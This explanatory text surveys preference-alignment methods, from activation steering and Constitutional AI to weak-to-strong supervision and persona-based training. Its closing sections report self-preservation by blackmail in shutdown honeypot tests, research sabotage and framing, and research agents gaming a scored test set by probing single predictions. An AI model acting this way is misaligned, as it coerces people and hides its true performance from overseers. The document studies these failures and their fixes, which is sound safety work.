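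Adila and colleagues tested the current version on four base models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families, with between 1 and 12 billion weights. The tasks were mathematics and coding, commonsense reasoning, writing, and red-teaming (trying to provoke harmful answers), and GPT-4 compared the responses. The researchers report gains of up to 19.9%, but the average net win (win percentage minus loss percentage) was only about 7.2 points. A model that won 40% of comparisons, lost 33% and tied 27% would score about the same.

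Contrastive activation addition, one of the baselines, adds the average difference between preferred and dispreferred activations to the model's activations. With human-labelled pairs, it had an average net win of about 7.4 points. Human labels therefore made almost no difference to the average in this comparison, which is the best evidence for AlignEZ's central claim.

The paper's examples of improvement are less convincing. In one, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. The unedited model answered $250 and the edited one $380. In another, David has three sisters who each have one brother, so David has no brothers. The unedited model answered three, and the edited one said it was impossible to tell. The red-teaming example is better. The unedited model wrote a thread calling global warming a hoax, while the edited one declined and explained the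 scientific consensus. Four examples can't settle much, but these suggest that the edit changes a model's manner and caution more readily than its reasoning.

AlignEZ can also steer a model towards several preferences at once. Adila and colleagues steered models towards answers that were helpful, harmless and humorous, and compared this with a prompt that asked for all three. Reward models scored each quality separately. Editing has an advantage over ordinary RLHF, which builds one balance of preferences into the weights, because a developer could in principle change the balance for each user without retraining. However, reward models' scores don't show whether users would like the results.

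### When the model's own examples are poor

Base models have had no training in following instructions, so they may write a good answer when asked for a bad one. To check, Adila and colleagues used a separate reward model to compare the two responses in each pair. On red-teaming, the supposedly helpful response won 73.6% of the time for Mistral's 12-billion-weight model but only 46.4% of the time for the 3-billion-weight Llama, so the labels on Llama's pairs were wrong slightly more often than right.

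In the first version's tests, AlignEZ helped more where a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of response apart, with some exceptions. It sometimes made a model worse. On one set of prompts, an edited Mistral model had a net win of −3 against the unedited one.

The paper also shows mathematically why noisy directions are a problem. Suppose a harmful direction has strength 1 on the concept it should remove, but also contains small random amounts of 101 other concepts. If those amounts have a standard deviation of 0.03, the theorem guarantees that at most about 9% of the harmful component remains on average. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the limit rises to 101%, which guarantees nothing. Many small errors can add up even when the direction mostly points at the right concept.

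### Finding the directions with labelled preferences

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*, doubted that a base model could supply the directions by itself. Earlier research on editing had dealt with single concepts, such as honesty, which the model had already learned. Liu and colleagues wanted to cover the whole range of human preferences, so their method, Representation Alignment from Human Feedback (RAHF), first trains the model on them.

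One version of RAHF trains a single model to write preferred responses under one instruction and dispreferred responses under another. The other version trains two models, one on each kind of response. Both versions then run the same response through the single model under each instruction, or through each of the two models, and subtract one set of activations from the other. Because the response is the same, the difference should reflect the preference rather than the words.

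RAHF trains a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights, so that the final model's activations match the original ones plus a multiple of the difference. This makes the edit permanent, so activations don't have to be edited during generation, but it requires training as well as labels.

Every method in the comparison started from the same fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. The second column gives how often GPT-4 preferred its responses to those of an older OpenAI model, and the third its average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning:

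| Training method | Wins against OpenAI model | Average on six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 73.5% | 55.9 |
| RLHF with PPO | 44.7% | 56.2 |
| DPO | 83.7% | 56.5 |
| RAHF, two models | 87.0% | 56.6 |
| RAHF, one model | 87.4% | 57.3 |

Human evaluators preferred the single-model version of RAHF in 41% of comparisons with DPO and preferred DPO in 21%, with ties in the rest. They preferred RAHF in 88% of comparisons with PPO and preferred PPO in 1%. But DPO is the fairer baseline, because GPT-4 had judged PPO far worse than plain fine-tuning, which suggests the researchers had probably not got PPO working well.

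Liu and colleagues took their preference pairs from UltraFeedback and describe them as human preferences, although GPT-4 labelled them. RAHF therefore shows that labelled pairs can be turned into a useful edit, but it does not show whether the labels must come from people.

The labels did matter, because performance fell on both chat benchmarks that Liu and colleagues tried when they left out the stage that teaches preferences and took the directions straight from the model. This seems to conflict with AlignEZ performing about as well as an edit based on human labels. A likely explanation is that averaging activations extracts little from good labels, whereas RAHF first trains whole models on them.

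Editing and training can also work together. In *Icon2*, Chen, Huang and colleagues use preference directions to produce training data. The model writes its own instructions, the method keeps those that fit the directions, and steering then produces the contrasting responses. AlignEZ can instead be applied after training. In the first version's tests, it gave a net win of 3.0 points to a Mistral model trained with DPO on 1% of a preference dataset, and 0.9 points when the model was trained on 25%. On this evidence, editing can partly substitute for preference data when there is very little of it, but becomes less useful as the data grows.

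### Choosing a goal from what the model has learned

A more ambitious argument for this approach concerns how a system gets its goals. A reward measures only how good an outcome was, and many different goals could have earned the same rewards. If labellers approve of both correct answers and agreeable ones, "be right" and "agree with the user" both fit most of the labels, and the system may learn the wrong goal.

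Predicting text provides a much richer signal, because every token shows what actually came next. In the process, a model may learn separate representations of correctness and agreement. Developers could then identify the representation they want and make it the goal, instead of trying to build the concept from rewarded examples.

The main objection is that developers could choose the wrong concept without noticing. A representation might match the human concept of honesty in every test but differ from it in an unfamiliar situation. Its effect could also change if the network kept learning. Reward training has these problems too, so the case for editing representations depends on whether concepts learned from a wide range of text carry over to new situations better than goals learned from rewards.

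Editing may also differ less from RLHF than it appears to. In theory, RLHF only changes the probabilities of text the starting model could already write, so it arguably selects from learned behaviour too. Editing would let developers specify the concept more directly, if they could interpret the model's representations well enough to find it.

Current steering also does less than this argument requires, which is to make a system judge its plans by the chosen representation. Adding an honesty vector to a chatbot's activations makes some words more probable, but it doesn't necessarily give the chatbot the goal of being honest.

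### How reliable the edits are

Finding a concept in a model's activations is much easier than using it to control the model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on both tasks for 500 concepts in instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. Methods that needed training data could use up to 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

To test detection, the researchers measured how often a method gave a higher score to a text with the concept than to one without it. To test steering, they had a language model score each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: containing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths, picked the one that scored best on half of the instructions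 and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was nearly the best detector but almost useless for steering. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains one direction for both purposes and was much better at steering. This suggests that developers who want control should optimise a direction for it. With every method, stronger edits made the model worse at following instructions. Prompting worked much better on the larger model, while steering with the difference between averages worked about as well on both.

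These results count against editing as a general means of control, but they are weaker evidence against AlignEZ. Prompting worked so well partly because the models had already been through post-training, which AlignEZ tries to replace. Many of the concepts were also narrow, often tied to particular words, so editing might work differently for a broad preference such as honesty.

Sparse autoencoders may have scored poorly partly because of how their features were selected. These networks learn, without labels, to break activations down into many features, and a language model then describes each one. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) came close to the LoRA score on the same benchmark by using a supervised procedure to choose and label the features.

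Average scores can hide steering failures on individual prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied contrastive activation addition on 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. If half the differences are (3, 4) and half are (3, −4), their average is (3, 0), which fits neither group well. Braun concludes that one straight direction is often too simple to capture a behaviour. Developers can check how similar the directions are before they steer. Changing the wording of the training prompts produced different vectors with similar performance, so better wording is unlikely to solve the problem.

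Steering methods may not transfer between models either. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other techniques on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse. AlignEZ's results on four models are therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on others.

Persona vectors apply the same idea to character traits. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait, automatically generates contrasting responses, and subtracts the average activations of one set from those of the other. A developer can subtract the resulting vector during generation to suppress the trait, or use the vector only to measure it. Measuring looks safer, because simple directions did much better at detection than at steering. A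 developer could track a trait such as sycophancy while fine-tuning a model on human feedback, and step in if it began to rise.

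## The view that the model can multiply a little human input

Developers can pay for a small amount of careful human judgement, rather than a million comparisons, and have a model extend it to the rest of the training data. People might write a page of principles, label a few thousand pairs, or supervise a model that is better at the task than they are. Supporters of this approach accept that human input is necessary, but claim that a pretrained model needs little of it because it has already learned most of what the input refers to.

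### A page of principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without any human labels for harm. They wrote about ten principles in ordinary language, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply them. They began with an assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it usually went along with harmful requests. The first stage works as follows:

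1. The assistant answers a prompt that crowdworkers wrote to provoke it. Asked for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. A written instruction asks it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It replies that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
3. A second instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. The new answer advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble.
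4. The assistant repeats steps 2 and 3 several times, each time with a principle drawn at random.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the prompts and the final answers, leaving out the criticism in between.

The second stage is RLHF, but a model supplies some of the labels. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A model then answers a multiple-choice question about which response better follows one of the principles, and its choice becomes the label. Bai and colleagues mixed these labels with human labels for helpfulness, trained one reward model on both, and used it for reinforcement learning. People still supplied the helpfulness labels, the harmful prompts and the principles.

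Anthropic made the change partly because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts in its earlier human data. The resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. With written principles, the team could ask for an assistant that declines and explains why, without collecting new labels.

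Before relying on a model's judgement, Bai and colleagues tested it on 438 pairs of responses that they had written and ranked themselves. Large models picked the better response much more accurately when they reasoned step by step first. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, approached the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

Crowdworkers later found the constitutional assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. But these crowdworkers had new instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, while the other assistant had learned from people who favoured evasion. The result shows that a few principles can replace a large set of labels for harm, but not that new labels collected under the new instructions would have done any worse.

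The principles contain very little information. Ten principles of 30 tokens each, at two bits per token, come to 600 bits, or 75 bytes, compared with roughly 64 kilobytes for Llama 2's preference labels. Bai and colleagues write that so few bits deserve careful study, and admit that they chose their own principles in a fairly ad hoc way. People can study a short constitution closely, whereas nobody can summarise what tens of thousands of labels jointly reward. But reading a principle doesn't show how the model applied it to each pair of responses, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that automating these decisions may also obscure them.

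### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

Constitutional AI changed several parts of the procedure at once, whereas Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, changed only the labels. They took public datasets of response pairs labeled with human preferences and had a large version of Google's PaLM 2 label the same pairs. They then fitted one reward model to each set of labels and used each to train a copy of a much smaller PaLM 2.

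To get a label, the researchers gave the large model the prompt, both responses and an instruction, and recorded the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". Models tend to favour a response because of its position, so they asked twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results. If the model gives a response a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other, the label is 0.7. Because the reward model trains on this fraction, it learns which choices are close. The labels agreed with people's more often when the large model explained its reasoning first.

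Human evaluators then compared the trained models:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

The differences between the two kinds of feedback are not statistically significant. For harmlessness, evaluators rated each response separately. They called 64% of the starting model's responses harmless, 76% after human feedback and 88% after AI feedback.

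In Lee and colleagues' experiment, AI feedback worked as a replacement for human feedback, but training on both kinds of label together brought no improvement over human labels alone. The researchers think other ways of combining the two might help.

The labeller didn't have to be larger than the model being trained. When the small PaLM 2 labelled the summaries, people preferred the result to the starting model 68% of the time. Lee and colleagues then removed the reward model, which becomes less reliable as the language model's responses grow less like those the reward model was fitted to. Instead, a labeller rated each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeller gave each one, and then rescaled. For helpful dialogue, the labeller was an exact copy of the starting model, and people preferred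 the trained model 66% of the time.

This is real self-improvement, but every model used as a labeller had already been instruction-tuned. The results are therefore better evidence of what a tuned model can judge than of what pretraining alone supplies. People had also chosen the prompts and the qualities to compare.

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels were more than 10 times cheaper than human ones. By Lambert's later figures, they are at least 500 times cheaper. At such prices, a developer who finds a flaw in the instructions can afford to relabel the whole dataset.

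### Rules, policies and current practice

OpenAI published two methods in 2024 that give the written principles more structure. One of them, rule-based rewards, uses short statements about a response, such as that it contains an apology or that it judges the user. A language model estimates whether each statement is true, and a weighted sum of these estimates becomes part of the reward. People write the rules and label a small set of responses to check the model's estimates. They also supply the preferences used to train a separate reward model for helpfulness.

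Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI developed for its o-series reasoning models, teaches the model the text of the company's safety policies. A model with the relevant policy in its prompt writes answers and reasoning that refers to the policy. A second model, which also has the policy, selects the good ones. Developers then fine-tune on these examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model has to learn to recall it. Reinforcement learning follows, in which a model again judges the answers. People write the policies but not the reasoning or the answers. This is close to training on documents about a constitution, except that the examples are answers to users.

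An April 2026 survey, which shares the title *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with Lambert's textbook, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response to another with the probability that a model does. Training on the model's probability works only as far as it matches the person's, and the trained model learns any consistent mismatch. For this reason, according to the survey, many systems keep some human supervision. The survey also describes recent research that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, using the human labels to correct the model's bias.

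### Votes that people have already cast

Another way to need fewer new labels is to start with judgements people have already made for other reasons. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, added a stage between ordinary pretraining and fitting a reward model. In this stage, which they called preference model pretraining, the model learned from millions of public comparisons of Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia passages before and after editors undid vandalism.

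If answer A had beaten answer B, the researchers turned that comparison into two new ones. They trained the model to score A higher with the tag "GOOD" than with the tag "BAD", and B higher with "BAD" than with "GOOD". The model learned to recognise good and bad texts without learning one site's exact ranking. When they later fitted the model to a new task with 500 pairs, this version was about 5 points more accurate on average than one trained on the original rankings. With 5,000 pairs, the advantage was about 2 points. Askell and colleagues suggest that the model has to unlearn a detailed ranking before it can learn a different one.

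They tested the extra stage on summaries, commonsense reasoning and five sets of questions about ethics. With 500 pairs, it clearly improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion weights, but it didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped large models, but less. Larger models apparently make better use of judgements about one subject when judging another, as we would expect if this view is right.

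However, the human input was small only if the millions of votes are left out. LIMA's training set also relied on Stack Exchange scores, and in both cases the developer saved money because the public had already done the work. Askell and colleagues also measured only how well the models predicted preferences. They expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion, but did not test that here.

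### Spreading two thousand labels

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, start with a small set of labelled pairs and let the model label the rest. Their method, SPA, works in rounds:

1. Developers train a fine-tuned model on the labelled pairs with DPO. Kim and colleagues used 2,000 pairs, or 3.3% of the UltraFeedback dataset.
2. The model writes two responses to each of several thousand new prompts.
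3. It scores each response by how much more probable the training so far has made it, and the response with the higher score becomes the preferred one.
4. Developers train the model on the new pairs with DPO, then return to step 2 with other prompts.

The score in step 3 is the DPO score, which is β times the natural logarithm of that change in probability, measured from the model before any preference training. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made one response about 3,000 times as probable and the other about 20 times as probable. Their scores are then 0.8 and 0.3, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first response a 62% chance of being better.

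Using the change in probability was essential. In a test of the second round, labels based on the change raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 11.9% to 19.6%. Labels based on the response's probability alone, which is also how *Generalist Reward Models* ranks responses, raised it only to 12.4%. The change reflects what the model learned from the 2,000 labels, while the raw probability mostly measures how ordinary a response is.

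SPA also accounts for wrong labels. In each round, it finds the 10% of pairs the model is least confident about and trains on them as if each label had a 10% chance of being wrong. It estimates confidence by exaggerating the changes that the current round has made to the model, which imitates a model further along in training.

Kim and colleagues ran three rounds with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts. All the models in this table started from versions of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on the same conversations:

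| Preference training | Labels used | Win rate against GPT-4 | Win rate adjusted for length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.7% | 7.6% | 6.34 |
| DPO on the seed labels | 2,000 | 7.7% | 9.0% | 6.81 |
| DPO on the whole dataset | 60,000 | 10.0% | 11.8% | 6.87 |
| Three rounds, prompted judge | 2,000 | 9.2% | 9.3% | 6.67 |
| Three rounds, separate reward model | about 500,000 | 9.5% | 11.9% | 6.98 |
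| SPA | 2,000 | 21.1% | 15.4% | 6.94 |

For the fourth row, the researchers used the seed labels to train a judge that read both responses and picked one. SPA improved much more with the same labels. The separate reward model did about as well as SPA in the first round but fell behind in the second. Kim and colleagues think it fell behind because it stayed fixed while the responses moved away from its training data, whereas SPA's judge changed with the responses.

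The comparison with the model trained on the whole dataset is less controlled, because that model trained once on ready-made pairs, while SPA repeatedly trained on the model's own fresh responses, where Lambert says labels help most. The advantage also nearly disappears on MT-Bench, where SPA brought almost no gain in coding and worsened performance in mathematics.

The 2,000 labels also came from a model rather than people, because GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. GPT-4 models are the judges in both benchmarks too. The experiment therefore shows that a model can generalize GPT-4's preferences from a small sample. Human preferences might generalize equally well, but they are noisier and differ between people.

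More seed labels still helped. After two rounds, the length-adjusted win rate was 10.4% with 0.8% of the labels, 16.2% with 3.3% and 18.5% with 10%. If people had supplied the labels at Lambert's prices, 2,000 would have cost $10,000–40,000 and 6,000 would have cost $30,000–120,000, so a developer might well choose to buy the larger set.

Kim and colleagues also tried the method with instruction tuning in place of seed labels. They took an instruction-tuned Mistral model and treated the difference between it and its base version as the preference to spread. The win rate rose from 6.3% to 9.8%, less than with seed labels.

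### Errors that grow from round to round

A model that labels its own training data can also spread its mistakes. The best-known example of this kind of training is the self-rewarding language model, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on a small set of human-written examples, then had it write several responses to each new prompt and rate them against a written scale. Training it with DPO on the best and worst responses produced the next model, which repeated the process. Over three rounds, the model became better at both following instructions and judging responses. Ideally, a better judge produces a better model, which is then a better judge, but a flaw that the model misses both when writing and when judging can grow in the same way.

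The formula for RLHF shows how quickly this could happen. In the earlier sycophancy example, with β at 0.5, a slight bias in the labels raised the rate at which a model endorsed a false claim from 20% to 34% in one round of training. If the trained model then becomes the new reference, the drift penalty no longer holds it to the original model, and a judge with the same bias raises the rate to 52% in a second round and 69% in a third. New human labels with the same bias would have the same effect, but people who see the new responses may notice that the model has started to flatter them.

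SPA shows a milder version of this problem with length. Its responses averaged 901 characters before preference training, 1,802 after the seed labels, 2,150 after the first round and 2,749 after the second, even though Kim and colleagues had limited the self-written training responses to 300 tokens to prevent this. A penalty on long responses reduced the second-round average to 2,448 characters but also reduced the length-adjusted win rate from 16.2% to 14.5%.

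The gains also ran out quickly. Between the second and third rounds, the ordinary win rate rose from 19.9% to 21.1%, while the length-adjusted rate fell from 16.2% to 15.4%. That drop could be due to chance, since using a different set of seed labels changed the rate by more. Phi-2, a smaller model, showed no clear improvement after the second round.

Correcting doubtful labels raised SPA's final win rate slightly, from 19.9% to 21.1%. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025) also starts from 2,000 labelled pairs, but it reweights the model's own labels so that noisy ones can't dominate training. It reports results as good as or better than those of methods with far more human labels. Such corrections work best on scattered errors, where the model's confidence is low. They would miss a bias in labels that the model gives with high confidence, just as Internal Coherence Maximization would miss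 a mistake that fits all the other labels.

### A small model as labeller

The labeller can also be a separate model that is far weaker than the one being trained. Tao and Li trained OPT-125M, which has only 125 million weights, on part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and had it label the rest. They then trained models with up to 13 billion weights on those labels, and others on the human labels for the same pairs. A separate reward model scored the models trained on the weak model's labels as high as those trained on human labels, or higher. When GPT-4 compared answers from the two groups, each group won about equally often. That test used 100 prompts for each pair of models, so it could easily have missed a difference of 5 points.

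OPT-125M's labels even worked better than labels from GPT-4, which had only a prompt describing what people wanted. A few thousand examples of the relevant preferences may help a labeller more than general ability does. The human labels were also not very reliable. When the weak model and the annotators disagreed, Tao and Li found that the weak model had chosen the better response in nearly half the cases.

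Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, improved on this by giving more weight to labels of which the weak model is sure. They turn the weak model into a small reward model and fit it to the human-labelled part of the data. If its scores for the two responses differ by a gap g, the pair's weight in training is

C = 2 × [1 / (1 + exp(−g)) − 0.5]

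A gap of 0 gives a weight of 0, a gap of 1 gives 0.46 and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. Pairs that the weak model can't tell apart therefore have almost no effect on the strong one.

Their weak models agreed with the human labels on only about 64% of the combined HH-RLHF pairs. This understates how often the models were right, because the labels contain errors too. If the human labels are right 84% of the time and the errors are independent, 64% agreement means the weak models are right about 71% of the time.

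For the main test, they trained the weak model on 30% of the human labels, then trained the strong model on the other 70% of the pairs, using the weak model's weighted labels. They measured how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's response above its starting model's. Averaged over four datasets, this win rate was 68.8% for an OPT model, compared with 66.4% when using all the human labels. For a Qwen model, the rates were 70.6% and 65.1%. With 20% of the labels, the method scored 70.3% on HH-RLHF, compared with 69.7% with all of them.

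These margins are small for single training runs, and the comparison favours the new method in two ways. Afzali and colleagues weighted only the weak model's labels, although human labels for nearly equal responses are also unreliable and might work better with less weight. The starting models also differed, because each was fine-tuned on the responses its own labeller preferred, and a worse starting model is easier to beat.

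Even 20% of HH-RLHF is a substantial amount of human input, about 34,000 labels. At Lambert's prices, those would cost between $170,000 and $680,000. The method would save most of the labelling cost, but the rest would still be a noticeable expense for a small laboratory.

### Teaching a model that knows more than its teacher

Weak labellers matter for another reason. If AI systems become better than people at most tasks, people will be the weak labellers. Research on weak-to-strong generalization studies this situation in advance, with a small model in the role of the human supervisor. Its usual measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

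share recovered = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the weak teacher's accuracy, "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on gold labels, and "result" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels. With a weak score of 60, a ceiling of 80 and a result of 72, the strong model has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60%. A strong model that copied its teacher, mistakes included, would recover 0%.

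Collin Burns, who had led the work on Contrast-Consistent Search, and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the problem in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 did better than its teacher, and it came close to GPT-3.5's level when they changed the training objective to let it keep its confident answers where the labels disagreed. The teacher's mistakes did the most damage on the preference data for ChatGPT's reward model, the test closest to RLHF. There, strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap between their teacher's performance and what they could reach with correct labels.

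*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights to teach one with 4 billion which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. The team then gave the problem to nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. If the teacher scored 60 and the ceiling were 80, the two results would correspond to scores of 64.6 and 79.4.

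One of the agents' best solutions, which recovered 93%, begins with Contrast-Consistent Search on the strong model's activations. This sorts texts into two groups, and the agents decided which group was true by choosing the assignment that agreed with the weak teacher more often. The teacher only needs to be right somewhat more than half the time to settle this. The full method also used the weak labels in other ways, but much of the knowledge came from the strong model.

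Another solution, which recovered 78%, treats each weak label as evidence to weigh against the strong model's own prediction. Suppose the teacher labels response A as better and is right 65% of the time, while the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is (0.65 × 0.2) / (0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.8), or about 32%, so the corrected label favours B. The method also estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and updates the labels as the strong model learns.

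Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, a shorter account of the project, describes the agents as closing almost the entire remaining gap. The agents couldn't see the labels of the test used to measure this, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept whichever scored best. Others changed a single prediction and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen these tricks and concede that the test set had in effect become part of the development process. The same caution applies to a follow-up, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, in which Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks of failures such as deception and sycophancy.

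The team applied two of the agents' solutions to new data in mathematics and coding, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best one worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where the strong model's first guesses were much worse.

The researchers also tried the second solution, based on Bayes' rule, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems and a set of preferences about helpfulness. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the range of chance. The method failed because the base model showed only weak preferences between the responses when it had to name one with a single token. Wen and colleagues suspect that they prompted the model in the wrong way, and that letting it reason before choosing might have produced stronger preferences. Until someone tests this, the failure could equally mean that the base model had no clear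 prediction of which response people would find more helpful.

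## The view that values are best taught through documents and reasons

No set of labels or examples can cover every situation an assistant will meet. On this view, a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of a character like the one it is playing. When the character is an AI, many of those expectations come from science fiction, where machines often lie, scheme and refuse to be switched off. Developers could therefore change how a model behaves in many situations at once by training it on texts that portray AI differently. This might take far less data than training it on examples of every situation.

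### The assistant as a character

To predict the next line of a novel or a forum thread, a language model has to represent the people in it, including what they want and how they talk. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that pretraining therefore teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, whose replies the user sees. The researchers do not claim the idea is new, but they collect the evidence for it.

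The theory predicts that each training example moves the Assistant towards the sort of character who would respond that way. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to put security flaws into code starts to express a desire to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious. If the prompts in the training data ask for insecure code, the effect disappears, because doing what the user asked doesn't suggest malice.

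We can illustrate this with Bayes' rule and invented numbers. Suppose a model initially gives a 50% probability to the Assistant being principled and 50% to its being self-serving. Both characters would answer a cooking question helpfully, so examples about cooking don't change the probabilities. Now add an example in which the Assistant passes up a chance to cheat. A principled character does this 90% of the time, and a self-serving one 60% of the time, perhaps because it didn't notice the chance or feared getting caught. The probability that the Assistant is principled rises to 60%. Suppose the Assistant also explains why cheating would be wrong. Among characters that pass up the chance, a principled one gives this explanation 60% of the time and a self-serving one 10%, so the probability rises to 90%.

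Statements about a character can have a similar effect. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Fiction also appears to influence what models say about themselves. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reply with a thought about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example in stories of AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this response.

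They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. If the underlying network had goals of its own and only acted out the Assistant, improving the character wouldn't remove those goals.

### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Anthropic applied this thinking to a serious failure in its Claude 4 models. In a fictional test, an AI agent with access to a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude sometimes threatened to expose the affair, and so did other developers' models. In related tests, the models could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, call such tests honeypots and describe how Anthropic dealt with the problem.

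They considered whether Claude's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had failed to cover it. They now think the gap in coverage was largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment data was standard chat data for RLHF, with no examples of an agent using tools. That had been enough when people mostly used the models for conversation.

Two observations support this diagnosis. In variants of a research-sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. Its training had apparently tied good behaviour to the Claude character without changing what the model expected of AIs in general. Misalignment also fell during later reinforcement learning, even without special preparation, which would be surprising if the rewards had caused the misalignment.

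Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change those expectations directly. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how its models should think and behave. Afterward, the model went through generic chat training. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories, though none of the stories targeted blackmail or the other behaviors tested.

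### Examples with and without reasons

The most obvious remedy was to train on situations like the test. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant with a strong goal could achieve it by acting unethically. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average misalignment rate on the three honeypots fell only from 22% to 15%.

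They then added instructions to the prompt when generating the responses, and removed the instructions before training. The best version told the assistant to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception, and defer to people's final decisions. The assistant had already avoided the unethical option every time without the instructions, but with them it tended to discuss its values instead of ignoring the temptation. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

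In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences cut more capacity without human approval. The assistant discusses the risks, suggests ways to speed up approval and lets the people responsible choose the threshold. The dataset contains no scenes of an AI protecting itself and is only about four times as large as LIMA's.

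| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, misbehaviour filtered out | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, more ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice dataset thus did as well as one 28 times its size. (Kutasov and colleagues say in their introduction that it reduced misalignment to zero, but their later figures imply about 1%.) The advice dataset also produced the best overall score on an older, broader test of misaligned behaviour. By contrast, training on scenarios like the honeypots can give false reassurance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more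 often than Claude Opus 4.5.

To make the advice, Claude drafted a user's question, revised it, and answered it under instructions to follow the constitution. It then reread the answer alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped revising the questions, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error. Without the final rewriting, it was 19%, slightly below the original 22%.

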